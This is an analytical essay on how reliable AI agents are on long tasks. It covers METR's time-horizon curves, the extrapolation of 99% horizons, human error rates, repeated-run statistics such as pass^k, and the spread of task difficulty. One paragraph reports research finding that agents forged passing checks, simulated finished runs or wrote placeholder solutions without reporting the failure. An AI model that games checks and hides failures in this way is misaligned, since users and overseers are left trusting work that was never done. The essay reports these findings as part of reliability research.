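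If slips are this common, people can do long work reliably only by catching them. Suppose an hour's work consists of 60 steps, each with a 1 in 200 chance of a slip that would ruin the result unless fixed. A person who caught none of their slips would succeed 74% of the time. A person would have to catch and fix about 97% of their slips to succeed 99% of the time, or about 98% if the chance of a slip were 1 in 100 per step.

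### Do people repair more errors than agents do?

Human success rates across task lengths seem to suggest that people do reach 99%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared them with a constant hazard rate, under which the chance of failing in the next minute stays the same throughout a task. At that rate, people who succeed half the time on 1.5-hour tasks would succeed 6% of the time on 12-hour tasks, but METR's testers still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the pattern might come from mixing people of different ability, since weaker people fail on shorter tasks while stronger people keep the average up on long ones.

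A success curve doesn't show which of these explanations is right. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that any curve of METR's form with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, if that rate varies between tasks. The testers' slope of 0.55 is well within that limit. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the explanations for agents, but a person who repeats a task already has experience with it.

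*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that software agents failed to notice their errors through their own reasoning in 76% of cases. They still solved 72% of tasks, because a failing test or an error message exposed the mistake. Agents operating a computer usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of tasks, because the computer gave them little feedback on whether a fix had worked. How well agents repair errors therefore depends heavily on feedback from their environment. There is no matching count for people on the same tasks, so it remains unproven that people repair errors better.

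### When to use the human rate

When an agent would replace a person, the person's own failures lower the success rate the agent needs to break even. For the $100 task with a $5,000 loss, the agent must succeed 98.2% of the time if people never fail, but only 93.2% if people succeed 95% of the time. In the second case, insisting on 99% could mean keeping people who cost more and fail more often than the agent.

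The human rate drops out if nobody would otherwise do the task. Suppose delegating the task costs C, success is worth V, and failure is worth nothing and causes a loss L. Using the agent pays off when

p > (C + L)/(V + L)

If V is $100 and the other figures stay the same, the agent again needs to succeed 98.2% of the time, no matter how often people would have failed. An absolute bar also makes sense when someone has set a limit on the harm. A hospital that can tolerate one wrong dose in 10,000 has the same limit whether a nurse or an agent makes the mistake.

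Comparing success rates can also mislead if people are more likely to notice that they have failed. A tester who gives up hands back an unfinished task, which wastes time but doesn't put wrong work into use. Suppose a person and an agent both fail 5% of the time, but the person reports four out of five failures and the agent reports none. The person then has unreported failures on 1% of tasks and the agent on 5%. The study of hidden failures found agents that wrote placeholder solutions, simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks where no automatic check would expose them. To replace a person who reports most failures, an agent has to match the person's rate of unreported failures, so it may well need to succeed 99% of the time even though the person doesn't.

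### What human data would settle it

METR could settle much of this by timing experts who already know the codebase or the field, and telling them to put reliability first. The experts would keep testing their work until they were confident in it, and their pay would depend on whether it was correct, with no bonus for speed. Agents would get the same instructions. For each failed attempt, METR would record whether the person submitted wrong work, gave up or ran out of time. Several experts would need to try each task, so that METR could tell whether a failure came from a hard task or from someone unsuited to it.

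Collecting such data from a hundred attempts at eight-hour tasks would cost at least $40,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour. Careful work would probably take longer than the fast attempts that set the current human times, and that extra time counts towards how long it takes to do the task oneself.

If careful experts submitted correct work 99% of the time on one-hour tasks, the testers' 57% would mostly reflect how METR ran its tests, and 99% would be a fair standard for an agent replacing those experts. If the experts reached only 95% on tasks known to be sound, employers would already be accepting a 5% failure rate, and an agent would need 99% only where its failures were more harmful or harder to notice than the experts' failures.

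## Can a 99% horizon be calculated from the 50% one?

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, but anyone can calculate one from its success curve, which gives a horizon at any success rate. Other researchers have fitted different curves to the same results, and most of those also give a 99% horizon. The curves give similar 50% horizons but very different 99% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in March 2026, the 99% horizon ranges from 8 seconds to 10 minutes, depending on the curve.

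### Three curves

Ord proposed the simplest curve in 2025 to explain METR's original results. It assumes a constant hazard rate, so the success rate halves every time a task gets longer by h, the 50% horizon, just as a radioactive substance loses half its atoms in each half-life:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

In Ord's model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 90% of 10-minute tasks would complete 81% of 20-minute ones. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about 1/7, and the 99% horizon about 1/70. Each further nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by about ten. Ord reasoned that a long task is a series of steps, any of which can ruin the attempt, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. He judged that his curve matched the data about as well as METR's, with one fitted parameter instead of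 two.

A hazard rate that changes during the task needs a second number. Hamilton (2026) used the Weibull curve, a standard tool for modeling how long patients or machine parts survive:

success rate = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ stretches or shrinks the curve, and κ sets its shape. If κ is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve matches Ord's. If κ is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part wearing out. If κ is below 1, it falls. At a κ of 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time the agent gets twice as far into a task. Hamilton found a κ below 1 for every model in METR's data, with the leading models between 0.6 and 0.9. METR's human testers were at about 0.37.

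A falling hazard rate sounds reassuring, and on long tasks it helps. But if two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower κ has more of its failures early on, so it does worse on short tasks. The 99% horizon is

h × (ln(1/0.99)/ln 2)^(1/κ) = h × 0.0145^(1/κ)

This is 1/110 of the 50% horizon when κ is 0.9, and about 1/1,160 when κ is 0.6.

In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that Hamilton's results had changed his mind, and that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He now thinks 99% horizons are probably shorter than 1/70 of the 50% ones. Zhao showed that these curves can't be used to tell whether the hazard rate really falls within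 a task, but calculating a 99% horizon requires only the shape of the curve.

On METR's logistic curve, the 99% horizon is h × (1/99)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. With a slope of 1, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, and a shallower slope makes the 99% horizon much shorter.

When failures are rare, the failure rate on all three curves is roughly proportional to the task's length raised to some power. The power is 1 for a constant hazard rate, κ for a Weibull curve and β for METR's curve. To cut the failure rate to a tenth, the task has to be about 10 times shorter if the power is 1, and about 50 times shorter if it is 0.6. The 99% horizon therefore depends above all on this power, which researchers have to estimate mostly from longer tasks, where failures are common.

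### Seven answers for one agent

In Barry's research note for METR, Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 719 minutes (just under 12 hours) and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

With a constant hazard rate, the 99% horizon is 719 × 0.0145, or 10.4 minutes. Calculating it from METR's curve also requires the slope, β. The 50% horizon is 719/70, or about 10.3, times the 80% horizon, so β is ln 4/ln 10.3, or about 0.595. The 99% horizon is then 719 minutes divided by 99^(1/0.595), which is about 2,260, giving 19 seconds.

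Barry also fitted other curves to Opus 4.6's results. He reported horizons at 50% and 80%, and the last column below extends his curves to 99%.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 12 hours | 3 h 51 min | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, assuming κ = 0.9 | 12 hours | 3 h 24 min | 6.5 minutes |
| Weibull, assuming κ = 0.6 | 12 hours | 1 h 49 min | 37 seconds |
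| Weibull, fitted to Opus 4.6 | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 8 min | 8 seconds |
| METR's logistic | 12 hours | 1 h 10 min | 19 seconds |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11 h 10 min | 1 h 17 min | 11 seconds |
| Logistic with one slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 2 minutes |

The longest of these 99% horizons are hard to defend, because the same curves give the wrong 80% horizon. Assuming a constant hazard rate gives an 80% horizon of nearly four hours, over three times METR's figure. METR's figure doesn't depend on the logistic formula, since Barry got about 67 minutes without assuming any overall shape for the curve, by estimating the success rate at each length mainly from tasks of similar length. The Weibull rows with an assumed κ have the same problem to a lesser degree, because they take the curve's shape from other models. When Barry fitted the Weibull curve to Opus 4.6 itself,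 κ was about 0.5, below Hamilton's range for leading models, and the 99% horizon fell to 8 seconds.

That leaves 99% horizons ranging from 8 seconds to 2 minutes, all from curves that fit the measured results reasonably well. On one-minute tasks, the fitted Weibull curve gives a success rate of 97.3%, METR's logistic 98.0% and the shared-slope logistic 99.5%. These success rates differ by just over two percentage points, but the 99% horizons differ by a factor of 16.

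Better statistics on the existing results won't settle which curve is right. Hamilton compared the Weibull and logistic curves on 14 AI models, and each curve fitted seven of them better. The two gave nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%. According to Ord, the Weibull's 99% horizons are about 1/20 of the logistic's. The gap is smaller for Opus 4.6, at 8 seconds with the Weibull and 19 with the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he thinks the bigger lesson may be that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

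Hamilton suggested collecting many results on easy tasks, where the curves differ most, but noted that if failure rates there were around 0.01%, telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Hamilton also noted that short tasks differ in kind from long ones. In METR's suite, a task of 8 or 19 seconds is a single step of a programmer's work. An agent that gets such steps right 99% of the time might not be dependable on a short piece of real work.

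### When there is no 99% horizon

All but one of the curves in the table approach 100% success as tasks get shorter. Barry capped the other at 99.5%, and it still has a 99% horizon of 11 seconds. A curve capped at 99% or less would have no 99% horizon, because its success rate would be below 99% at every task length above zero.

An agent could have such a ceiling if it misread one instruction in 80, or sometimes stopped early for no clear reason, whatever the length of the task. Hamilton thinks even the best systems have some background rate of random error, and objects that the logistic curve makes failure on very short tasks look almost impossible. His Weibull curve also approaches 100% success as tasks get shorter, but more slowly.

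Barry's curve with the 99.5% ceiling predicted new results about as well as the one without it, so METR's data can't reliably distinguish a 99.5% ceiling from no ceiling. A slightly lower ceiling of 98.9% would make a 99% claim false for tasks of every length. The only way to find an agent's ceiling is to measure its success on easy tasks directly.

### Why the top of the curve is so loose

Because METR's curve has only two numbers, improvement on very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon, and the effect is larger at 99%. On a logistic curve, the two published horizons determine the 99% horizon:

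99% horizon = (80% horizon)^3.3 / (50% horizon)^2.3

The 50% horizon is in the denominator of the formula for the 99% horizon, so if an agent's 50% horizon doubles and its 80% horizon stays the same, the calculated 99% horizon falls to a fifth of what it was. This can happen even if the agent's performance on short tasks hasn't changed.

Claude Mythos Preview has an 80% horizon of about four hours, but its 50% horizon is too long for TH1.1 to measure reliably. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. If it is 32 hours, the 99% horizon is only 2 minutes. With the 80% horizon fixed, doubling the 50% horizon, the usual measure of capability, makes the calculated 99% horizon about five times shorter.

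Changing the tasks can lower the 50% and 80% horizons while raising the 99% horizon. About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, and Barry recalculated the horizons without them, in case models had seen them in training. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, and its 80% horizon fell from about 70 to 51 minutes. The 99% horizon from the same curve would rise from 19 to about 22 seconds.

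Failures on easy tasks can also distort the curve. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the recorded passes and failures as probable as possible, which gives a lot of weight to failures that the curve makes very unlikely. One failure on a task where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success counts as much as ten failures on tasks where it gives 50%. A few failures on very short tasks therefore pull the top of the curve down. Since the curve has only one slope, it becomes shallower everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. Results on very long tasks could correct this, but TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

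To measure the effect, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes on every run. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve no longer had to fit failures on short tasks and became steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. Other models' 50% horizons changed much less, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the limit of the task suite.

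The implied 99% horizon increases far more, from 19 seconds to around 4 minutes. Even that is too short for the altered data, in which the agent never fails a task shorter than 15 minutes. The new curve gives a success rate of about 97% at 15 minutes because it must start falling early enough to fit the failures on tasks that take hours.

A more flexible curve could fit high and low success rates separately. In his list of limitations for METR, Kwa recommends one for anyone who wants to measure horizons at high success rates and has enough tasks. But he says the current suite is too small to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. METR also wanted a method that was easy to understand and quick enough to repeat about 300,000 times, mostly to estimate uncertainty.

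### How far the choice of curve matters

Barry tried 11 alternatives to METR's fit. Some kept the logistic curve but gave all models the same slope, added a ceiling or reduced the influence of surprising results. Others used a different formula, or no formula, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. Most alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's fit, by up to 35% for recent models, and many gave a higher 80% horizon. Nearly all the alternative estimates fell within METR's published error bars, and Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of method.

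That is reassuring about the 50% horizon and fairly reassuring about the 80% one. But on METR's curve, doubling the 80% horizon without changing the 50% horizon makes the 99% horizon ten times longer.

Changing the formula can change the estimate much more than that. One of Barry's alternatives was a Cauchy curve, which allows for many more surprising failures on easy tasks. A Cauchy curve through Opus 4.6's published 50% and 80% horizons puts the 99% horizon at far less than a billionth of a second. That answer is physically impossible, but it comes from extending a curve beyond the data, just as the 19-second estimate does.

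To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and checked how well it predicted the missing results. The logistic curve with a shared slope did best, on squared error and on the probability it gave to the actual results. Predictions kept improving as the models' slopes were pulled closer together, and were best when the slopes were identical. METR's curve, the Weibull curve, the logistic with a ceiling and the local estimate did about as well as each other.

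This gives some reason to prefer the shared slope's 2 minutes to METR's 19 seconds. METR's slope estimate for any one model is very noisy, and calculating the 99% horizon magnifies that noise. But Barry's comparison scores predictions over the whole suite, where most of the information comes from task lengths at which the curves nearly agree. A curve can score best in this comparison and still be wrong about whether an agent fails one easy task in 50 or one in 200.

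### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

Extrapolation must also account for Nguyen and Fithian's finding that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Their model replaces the straight line in the logistic fits with a single curve shared by all the AIs. METR had tried curves before with less success, probably because it fitted a separate one to each AI.

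Nguyen and Fithian tested two versions of their model against the shared-slope logistic that had performed best in Barry's comparison. Both versions did better on all 12 measures of how well each method predicted results on unseen families of tasks. Most of the improvement came from AIs with 50% horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For the strongest AIs, the straight and bending versions nearly coincided.

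So the flat stretch has little effect on current agents' 50% horizons. It matters more for a 99% horizon because extrapolating from hours down to seconds means crossing it. METR's curve for Opus 4.6 rises from an 87% success rate on 30-minute tasks to 97% on two-minute tasks. If tasks of those lengths are about equally hard for AI, the agent's success rate should rise by less than 10 percentage points between them, and would have to rise more at other lengths.

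A 99% horizon that fell inside the stretch from 2 to 30 minutes would also be extremely sensitive to small changes in success rate. Suppose, for simplicity, that difficulty is constant across the stretch and an agent succeeds on 98.5% of the tasks in it. Its 99% horizon is then below 2 minutes. If a new version succeeds on 99.5% of the same tasks, its 99% horizon is above 30 minutes, so a gain of one percentage point has lengthened the horizon at least fifteenfold. In reality difficulty rises a little across the stretch, so the jump would be less abrupt, but two agents with 99% horizons of 5 and 20 minutes might still be almost identical.

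For someone deciding whether to delegate ten-minute tasks, the success rate on ten-minute tasks is more useful than a horizon and requires no extrapolation.

### Would the 99% horizon grow at the same rate?

In its FAQ, METR says that the trends in the 50% and 80% horizons are very similar, so it expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Even if that is right, a similar growth trend doesn't establish how long the 99% horizon is today.

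The first version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 80% horizon grew as fast as the 50% one but was roughly five times shorter. By METR's formula, if the 80% horizon is four times shorter than the 50% one, the 99% horizon is 99 times shorter. If the 80% horizon is six times shorter, the 99% horizon is 380 times shorter. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 10 times shorter and the calculated 99% horizon is about 2,260 times shorter.

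The two trends also agree partly because METR reads both horizons off the same two-parameter curve. If every model had the same slope, the horizons at 50%, 80% and 99% would all grow at the same rate, regardless of the results on the easiest tasks. The similar trends therefore show that slopes haven't drifted much on average, but they don't separately measure progress at each level of reliability.

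Slopes have differed between models, and the 99% horizons found by extending METR's curves show no sign of steady growth. The table uses the figures METR published before and after March 2026, when it fixed the error that had made its curves too shallow. The corrected figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are those quoted in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026).

| Model | Version of the fit | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Calculated 99% horizon |
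|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | before the fix | 59 min | 15 min | 38 seconds |
| GPT-5 | before the fix | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 29 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | before the fix | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 7 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | after the fix | 55 min | 20 min | 1.9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | after the fix | 12 hours | 70 min | 19 seconds |

From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew thirteenfold and the 80% horizon 3.5-fold, but the calculated 99% horizon fell to a sixth of its earlier value. The two corrected rows come from different versions of the task suite, but that probably explains little of the change, since METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was almost the same on both. The 99% figures are also fragile. Between the table's two sets of figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 50% horizon changed by 7% and the 99% horizon tripled.

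The calculated 99% horizon falls whenever the 50% horizon grows faster than the 80% one, even if the agent's record on short tasks improves, so this decline doesn't show that agents have become less dependable on short tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's figure of 2 to 10 minutes alone would reverse it. None of these figures measures the true 99% horizon, so they don't refute METR's expectation, and METR can't use its curves to confirm it either.

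The best evidence for METR's view is Barry's finding that a single slope for all models predicts new results better than separate slopes. If the slopes are the same, Opus 4.6's 99% horizon should have grown as fast as its 50% horizon, and the decline in the table is noise. But a shared slope best describes the middle of the curve, where most of the failures are. Engineers could make agents better at long tasks without removing the causes of occasional failures on easy ones, and the 99% horizon would then grow more slowly than the 50% horizon or not exist.

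The flat stretch gives another reason to doubt that the trends would match from year to year. If the 99% horizon has to cross it, that horizon would probably stall at around two minutes, then jump to half an hour once agents became slightly more reliable. The 50% horizon crossed the same stretch years ago. The two horizons could therefore have the same average growth over a decade but grow at very different rates in any one year.

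If METR is right about growth, different estimates of the 99% horizon imply different dates for when agents will reach a given task length at that reliability. Ord estimated in 2025, using a constant hazard rate and horizons that doubled every seven months, that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. With the more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation gives a lag of about 22 months. The lag would be 28 months under the shared-slope curve for Opus 4.6, 40 under METR's own curve, and 44 under the fitted Weibull. The choice of curve alone could therefore make a forecast of when agents will reach 99% on day-long tasks wrong by nearly two years. Mahendrakar similarly concludes, in a preprint cited by Zhao, that the choice between accounts of failure barely affects the 50% trend but affects every forecast at high reliability.

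## Does a 99% rate describe repeated attempts or different tasks?

A success curve gives an agent's average success rate at each task length, but agents that fail in different ways can have the same average. Suppose two agents each succeed 99% of the time on the same 100 tasks. One solves 99 of them on every run and always fails the same one. The other has a random 1% chance of failing each task on any run.

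| | Fixed failures | Random failures |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 99% | 99% |
| Chance of solving a task on all of eight runs | 99% | 92% |
| Chance of solving a task at least once in two runs | 99% | 99.99% |
| Success rate on the worst task | 0% | 99% |

Someone who hands over a single task once has no reason to prefer either agent. The difference matters when the same task comes up again, either because the first attempt failed or because the work recurs.

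Retrying helps only when failures are random. In that case, a second attempt raises the success rate from 99% to 99.99%, provided a check reliably recognizes success. An agent that always fails the same one task in 100 will fail it however often it tries, but its user can find out which task that is and do it by hand. The agent then succeeds on every task it still gets. When failures are random, the user can't prevent them by keeping certain tasks from the agent, and has to check every result or accept one failure in 100.

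Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, prefer failures that recur on the same tasks, because people can debug them or put guardrails around them. Their example is an airline's customer service agent that gets the same refund request five times, approving it three times and denying it twice. An agent that always got the same 60% of requests right would be much easier to manage.

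That advantage depends on somebody noticing the failures and recognizing the next task of the same kind. If nobody does, fixed failures can do more damage than random ones because they all fall on the same kind of task. If 1,000 customers ask a question the agent always gets wrong, all 1,000 get a wrong answer, whereas about ten would if the agent failed at random 1% of the time.

The second row of the table is pass^8. In general, pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. The creators of τ-bench, a test in which agents handle customer service requests, proposed it in 2024. Its counterpart, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k runs. To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task n times, count the successes c, and calculate what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

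pass^k for one task = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If an agent succeeds on 9 of 10 runs, its estimated pass^2 on that task is 80% and its pass^8 is 20%. A true success rate of 90% would give a pass^8 of 43%. The estimate for a single task is therefore very rough, and only the average over many tasks is informative.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) treats a pass^k far below pass@k as a sign that success depends heavily on chance. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves on every run, on some runs and on none. Random failures are in the second group and fixed failures are in the third.

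### How often repeated runs agree

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. These tasks are close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, but if each run had been a coin toss, all six runs of a task would have had the same result only 3% of the time. So when someone gives GPT-5 a two-hour task, the outcome depends more on the task than on luck during the run.

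Repeated runs usually agree across the whole suite. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by AI system and task and found that 83% of the groups were unanimous, meaning all passes or all failures. Their fitted success curves predicted about 60%, assuming independent runs and the same success rate on every task of the same length. Even 60% is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given system. The additional agreement means that the time a task takes humans leaves out much of what makes it hard for an AI.

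How hard a task is depends partly on which AI system attempts it. One system may reliably solve a task that another of equal overall ability fails. Nguyen and Fithian's fullest statistical model gives each task a single difficulty shared by all systems, but they still had to let runs by the same system on the same task agree more often than that difficulty would predict.

Passing every one of a few runs is weak evidence that an agent is 99% reliable. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will pass six runs in a row 53% of the time, and one that succeeds only 61% of the time still has a 5% chance of doing so. GPT-5 could therefore have had a failure rate of several percent, or much more, on some of the tasks it "always" solved.

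Results on the same task can also vary far more between runs than they do in METR's data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of runs and solved 47% of tasks in all 20 runs (its pass^20). If it had had a 58% chance on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.002%, so most of its successes came from tasks that it solved almost every time. Kimi-K3 was much less consistent. It solved 94% of tasks at least once but had a pass^20 under 18%, so its results were mixed on at least three quarters of the tasks.

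Which of these agents is better depends on whether the user can check the work. If checks are reliable and failed runs do no harm, Kimi-K3 can eventually complete nearly every task. If the user can't check the work, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 are better choices. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. A ranking by average success would not show this difference, because GPT-6 Astra came fifth on single runs but second on pass^20.

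The pattern can also change with the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved each task labeled "stop" either all three times or never, since its pass^3 equaled its pass@3. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on the "stop" tasks and steadier on those labeled "go", while Claude Sonnet 5 showed the reverse. On a third group, "divert", 11 of the 13 agents solved no task all three times, and the best agent solved 11% of the tasks all three times.

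### Typical tasks and average tasks

If tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty, an 80% success rate on "one-hour tasks" can mean two things, which Jonas Moss (2026) calls typical and marginal in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The typical rate is the agent's chance of success on a task of average difficulty for its length. The marginal rate is its average chance of success over all tasks of that length, which is what someone needs to know before handing over a task of unknown difficulty.

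The success rate on a typical task and the average rate across tasks agree at 50% but not above it, because success rates can't exceed 100%. Suppose a third of one-hour tasks are typical, and an agent's odds of success on them are 4 to 1, or 80%. Another third have odds 20 times better, and the last third have odds 20 times worse. The agent's success rates in the three groups are then 80%, 99% and 17%, which average 65%. The average is below 80% because the rate on easy tasks is only 19 percentage points higher than the typical rate, while the rate on hard tasks is 63 points lower. If the typical rate were 50%, the three rates would be 50%, 95% and 5%, which average 50%.

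An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on a typical task would average only 94% across the same mix of tasks. To average 99%, it could fail a typical task only about once in 680 runs.

Moss reanalyzed METR's data with a model in which a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take, plus a random amount for each task. The marginal 80% horizons were roughly a tenth as long as the typical ones. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one 0.8 minutes, compared with 15 minutes in METR's original paper. Moss concluded that METR had calculated something close to the typical horizon and had therefore overstated what agents could do at 80% by a factor of about ten.

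METR's side replied in the comments that its curve is already close to marginal. The results METR uses to fit the curve around one hour include every run on every task of that length, hard and easy, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve shallower and METR doesn't have to model it separately. METR couldn't have calculated a typical horizon, because it never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. Moss accepted that it was wrong to call METR's figures typical, but was also reluctant to call them marginal.

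That reply doesn't explain why Moss's marginal horizons were so much shorter than METR's. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, Moss estimated about 5 minutes and METR estimated 42. A statistician who works with METR had also calculated marginal horizons, using another Bayesian model. Its 80% horizons for recent leading models were about twice METR's, though mostly within METR's error bars, and many of its 50% horizons were also higher.

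The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks that no person had completed, whose human times are only estimates. The statistician recalled that when METR had both an estimate and a measured time for a task, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss treated all human times as exact, so a three-hour task estimated at one hour would look like an unusually hard one-hour task. Such errors exaggerate the spread in difficulty, which shortens the marginal horizon. The other model used only tasks with measured times to calculate horizons. Moss agreed that this could explain the gap, and that estimates of 80% horizons depend heavily on prior assumptions.

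Both sides agreed that the marginal rate is the right one, and METR's 80% horizons are probably not ten times too long for tasks when we know how long they take humans. But people deciding whether to delegate a task rarely know how long it would take a human. If their guesses are as rough as METR's estimates, some tasks they think would take an hour would take three, and the agent will succeed on their "one-hour tasks" less often than METR's curve suggests.

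### What repeated runs add to a success curve

Differences in difficulty also make it hard to tell how failures arise during a task. Hamilton and Ord concluded from METR's data that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on, but Zhao showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same success curve.

Suppose, for example, that half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and that the hazard rate stays constant within each task. An agent's chance of success halves with every ten hours of task length on easy tasks and every 30 minutes on hard ones.

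| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average | If all tasks had the same constant hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 25% | 59% | 54% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 6% | 47% | 29% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 0.4% | 38% | 8% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0% | 29% | 0.7% |

The average success rate falls much more slowly than it would with a single constant hazard rate, because hard tasks account for most of the early failures and nearly all the successes on longer tasks are on easy ones. This can make the agent appear to become safer after the first hour, even though it doesn't.

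Zhao's general model gives each task its own hazard rate, which can rise or fall as the task goes on. The success rate on one task is

exp(−Z × (t/s)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and s sets the time scale. Z measures how hard the task is for its length and varies from task to task. The number k works like Hamilton's κ, where 1 means a constant hazard rate, but k describes what happens within a single task.

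Averaging over tasks with different values of Z gives the success curve. Zhao proved that a METR curve with slope β can come from any value of k that is at least β. A curve with a slope of 0.8 fits a falling hazard rate (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) and a rising one (k = 2) equally well, and more data on single runs could not distinguish them. The curve shows whether the hazard rate rises or falls only if β is above 1, in which case the rate must rise. For most recent models, β is below 1. The same problem affects Hamilton's Weibull curves. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard rate, but a Weibull fit gave a κ of 0.53, which would ordinarily suggest that the rate falls steeply.

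Repeated runs supply some of the missing information. If the runs are independent, an agent's chance of succeeding twice on a task is the square of its chance of succeeding once. Squaring the formula above doubles the exponent, so the chance of succeeding twice on tasks of one length equals the chance of succeeding once on tasks 2^(1/k) times as long.

With a constant hazard rate, that factor is 2, so doing a one-hour task twice is as risky as doing a two-hour task once. It is as risky as a four-hour task if k is 0.5, and as a task of 1 hour 25 minutes if k is 2. Researchers can therefore estimate k by measuring how far apart the pass^2 curve and the ordinary success curve are. If the agent failed the same tasks on every attempt, the two curves would coincide.

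Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs. In the analyses Zhao counts as formal evidence, no model's 95% interval fell entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard rate. Several models appeared to have a rising one. For Claude Opus 4.6, succeeding twice at a task was as hard as succeeding once at a task about 1.45 times as long (interval 1.22 to 1.90), compared with 2 times as long under a constant hazard rate.

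The evidence for a rising hazard rate is strongest in the original version of METR's task suite, where the intervals for all five leading models (those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes) included only rising rates. In the later version, TH1.1, this was true of nine of the ten leading models. But when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, it was true of three of the five models in the original suite and none of the ten in TH1.1.

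Correlated runs could also produce this result, for example if one server fault made several runs fail together. Zhao guarded against this by comparing only runs from batches started at different times. All five leading models in the original suite still had intervals on the rising side, but only three of the five that Zhao could test in TH1.1 did. Opus 4.6 was not among those three because its interval now reached just past 2. A direct test found no such correlation, but in simulations the test detected a modest correlation at most 13% of the time.

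Other assumptions can't be checked with METR's data. Zhao assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length and that METR's logistic formula describes the overall curve correctly. Reading k as a hazard rate also requires the first hour of a two-hour task to be like a one-hour task. If it isn't, a k above 1 might only mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than the time humans need for them increases. Zhao suggests settling this by running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping the task at different points. Researchers could also insert errors partway through to see whether the agents recover.

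*The reliability gap* (2026), a preprint by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, measured the effect on horizons more directly. Zhao reports that it fitted pass^4 curves to the same METR data to find the task length, in human time, at which four runs all succeed half the time. Averaged over models, this length was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in the original suite and 2.39 times shorter in TH1.1. In Zhao's model, a constant hazard rate would make it four times shorter. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard and the slope were 0.8, it would be about eight times shorter. Requiring four successes in a row therefore shortens the horizon much less than random failures would.

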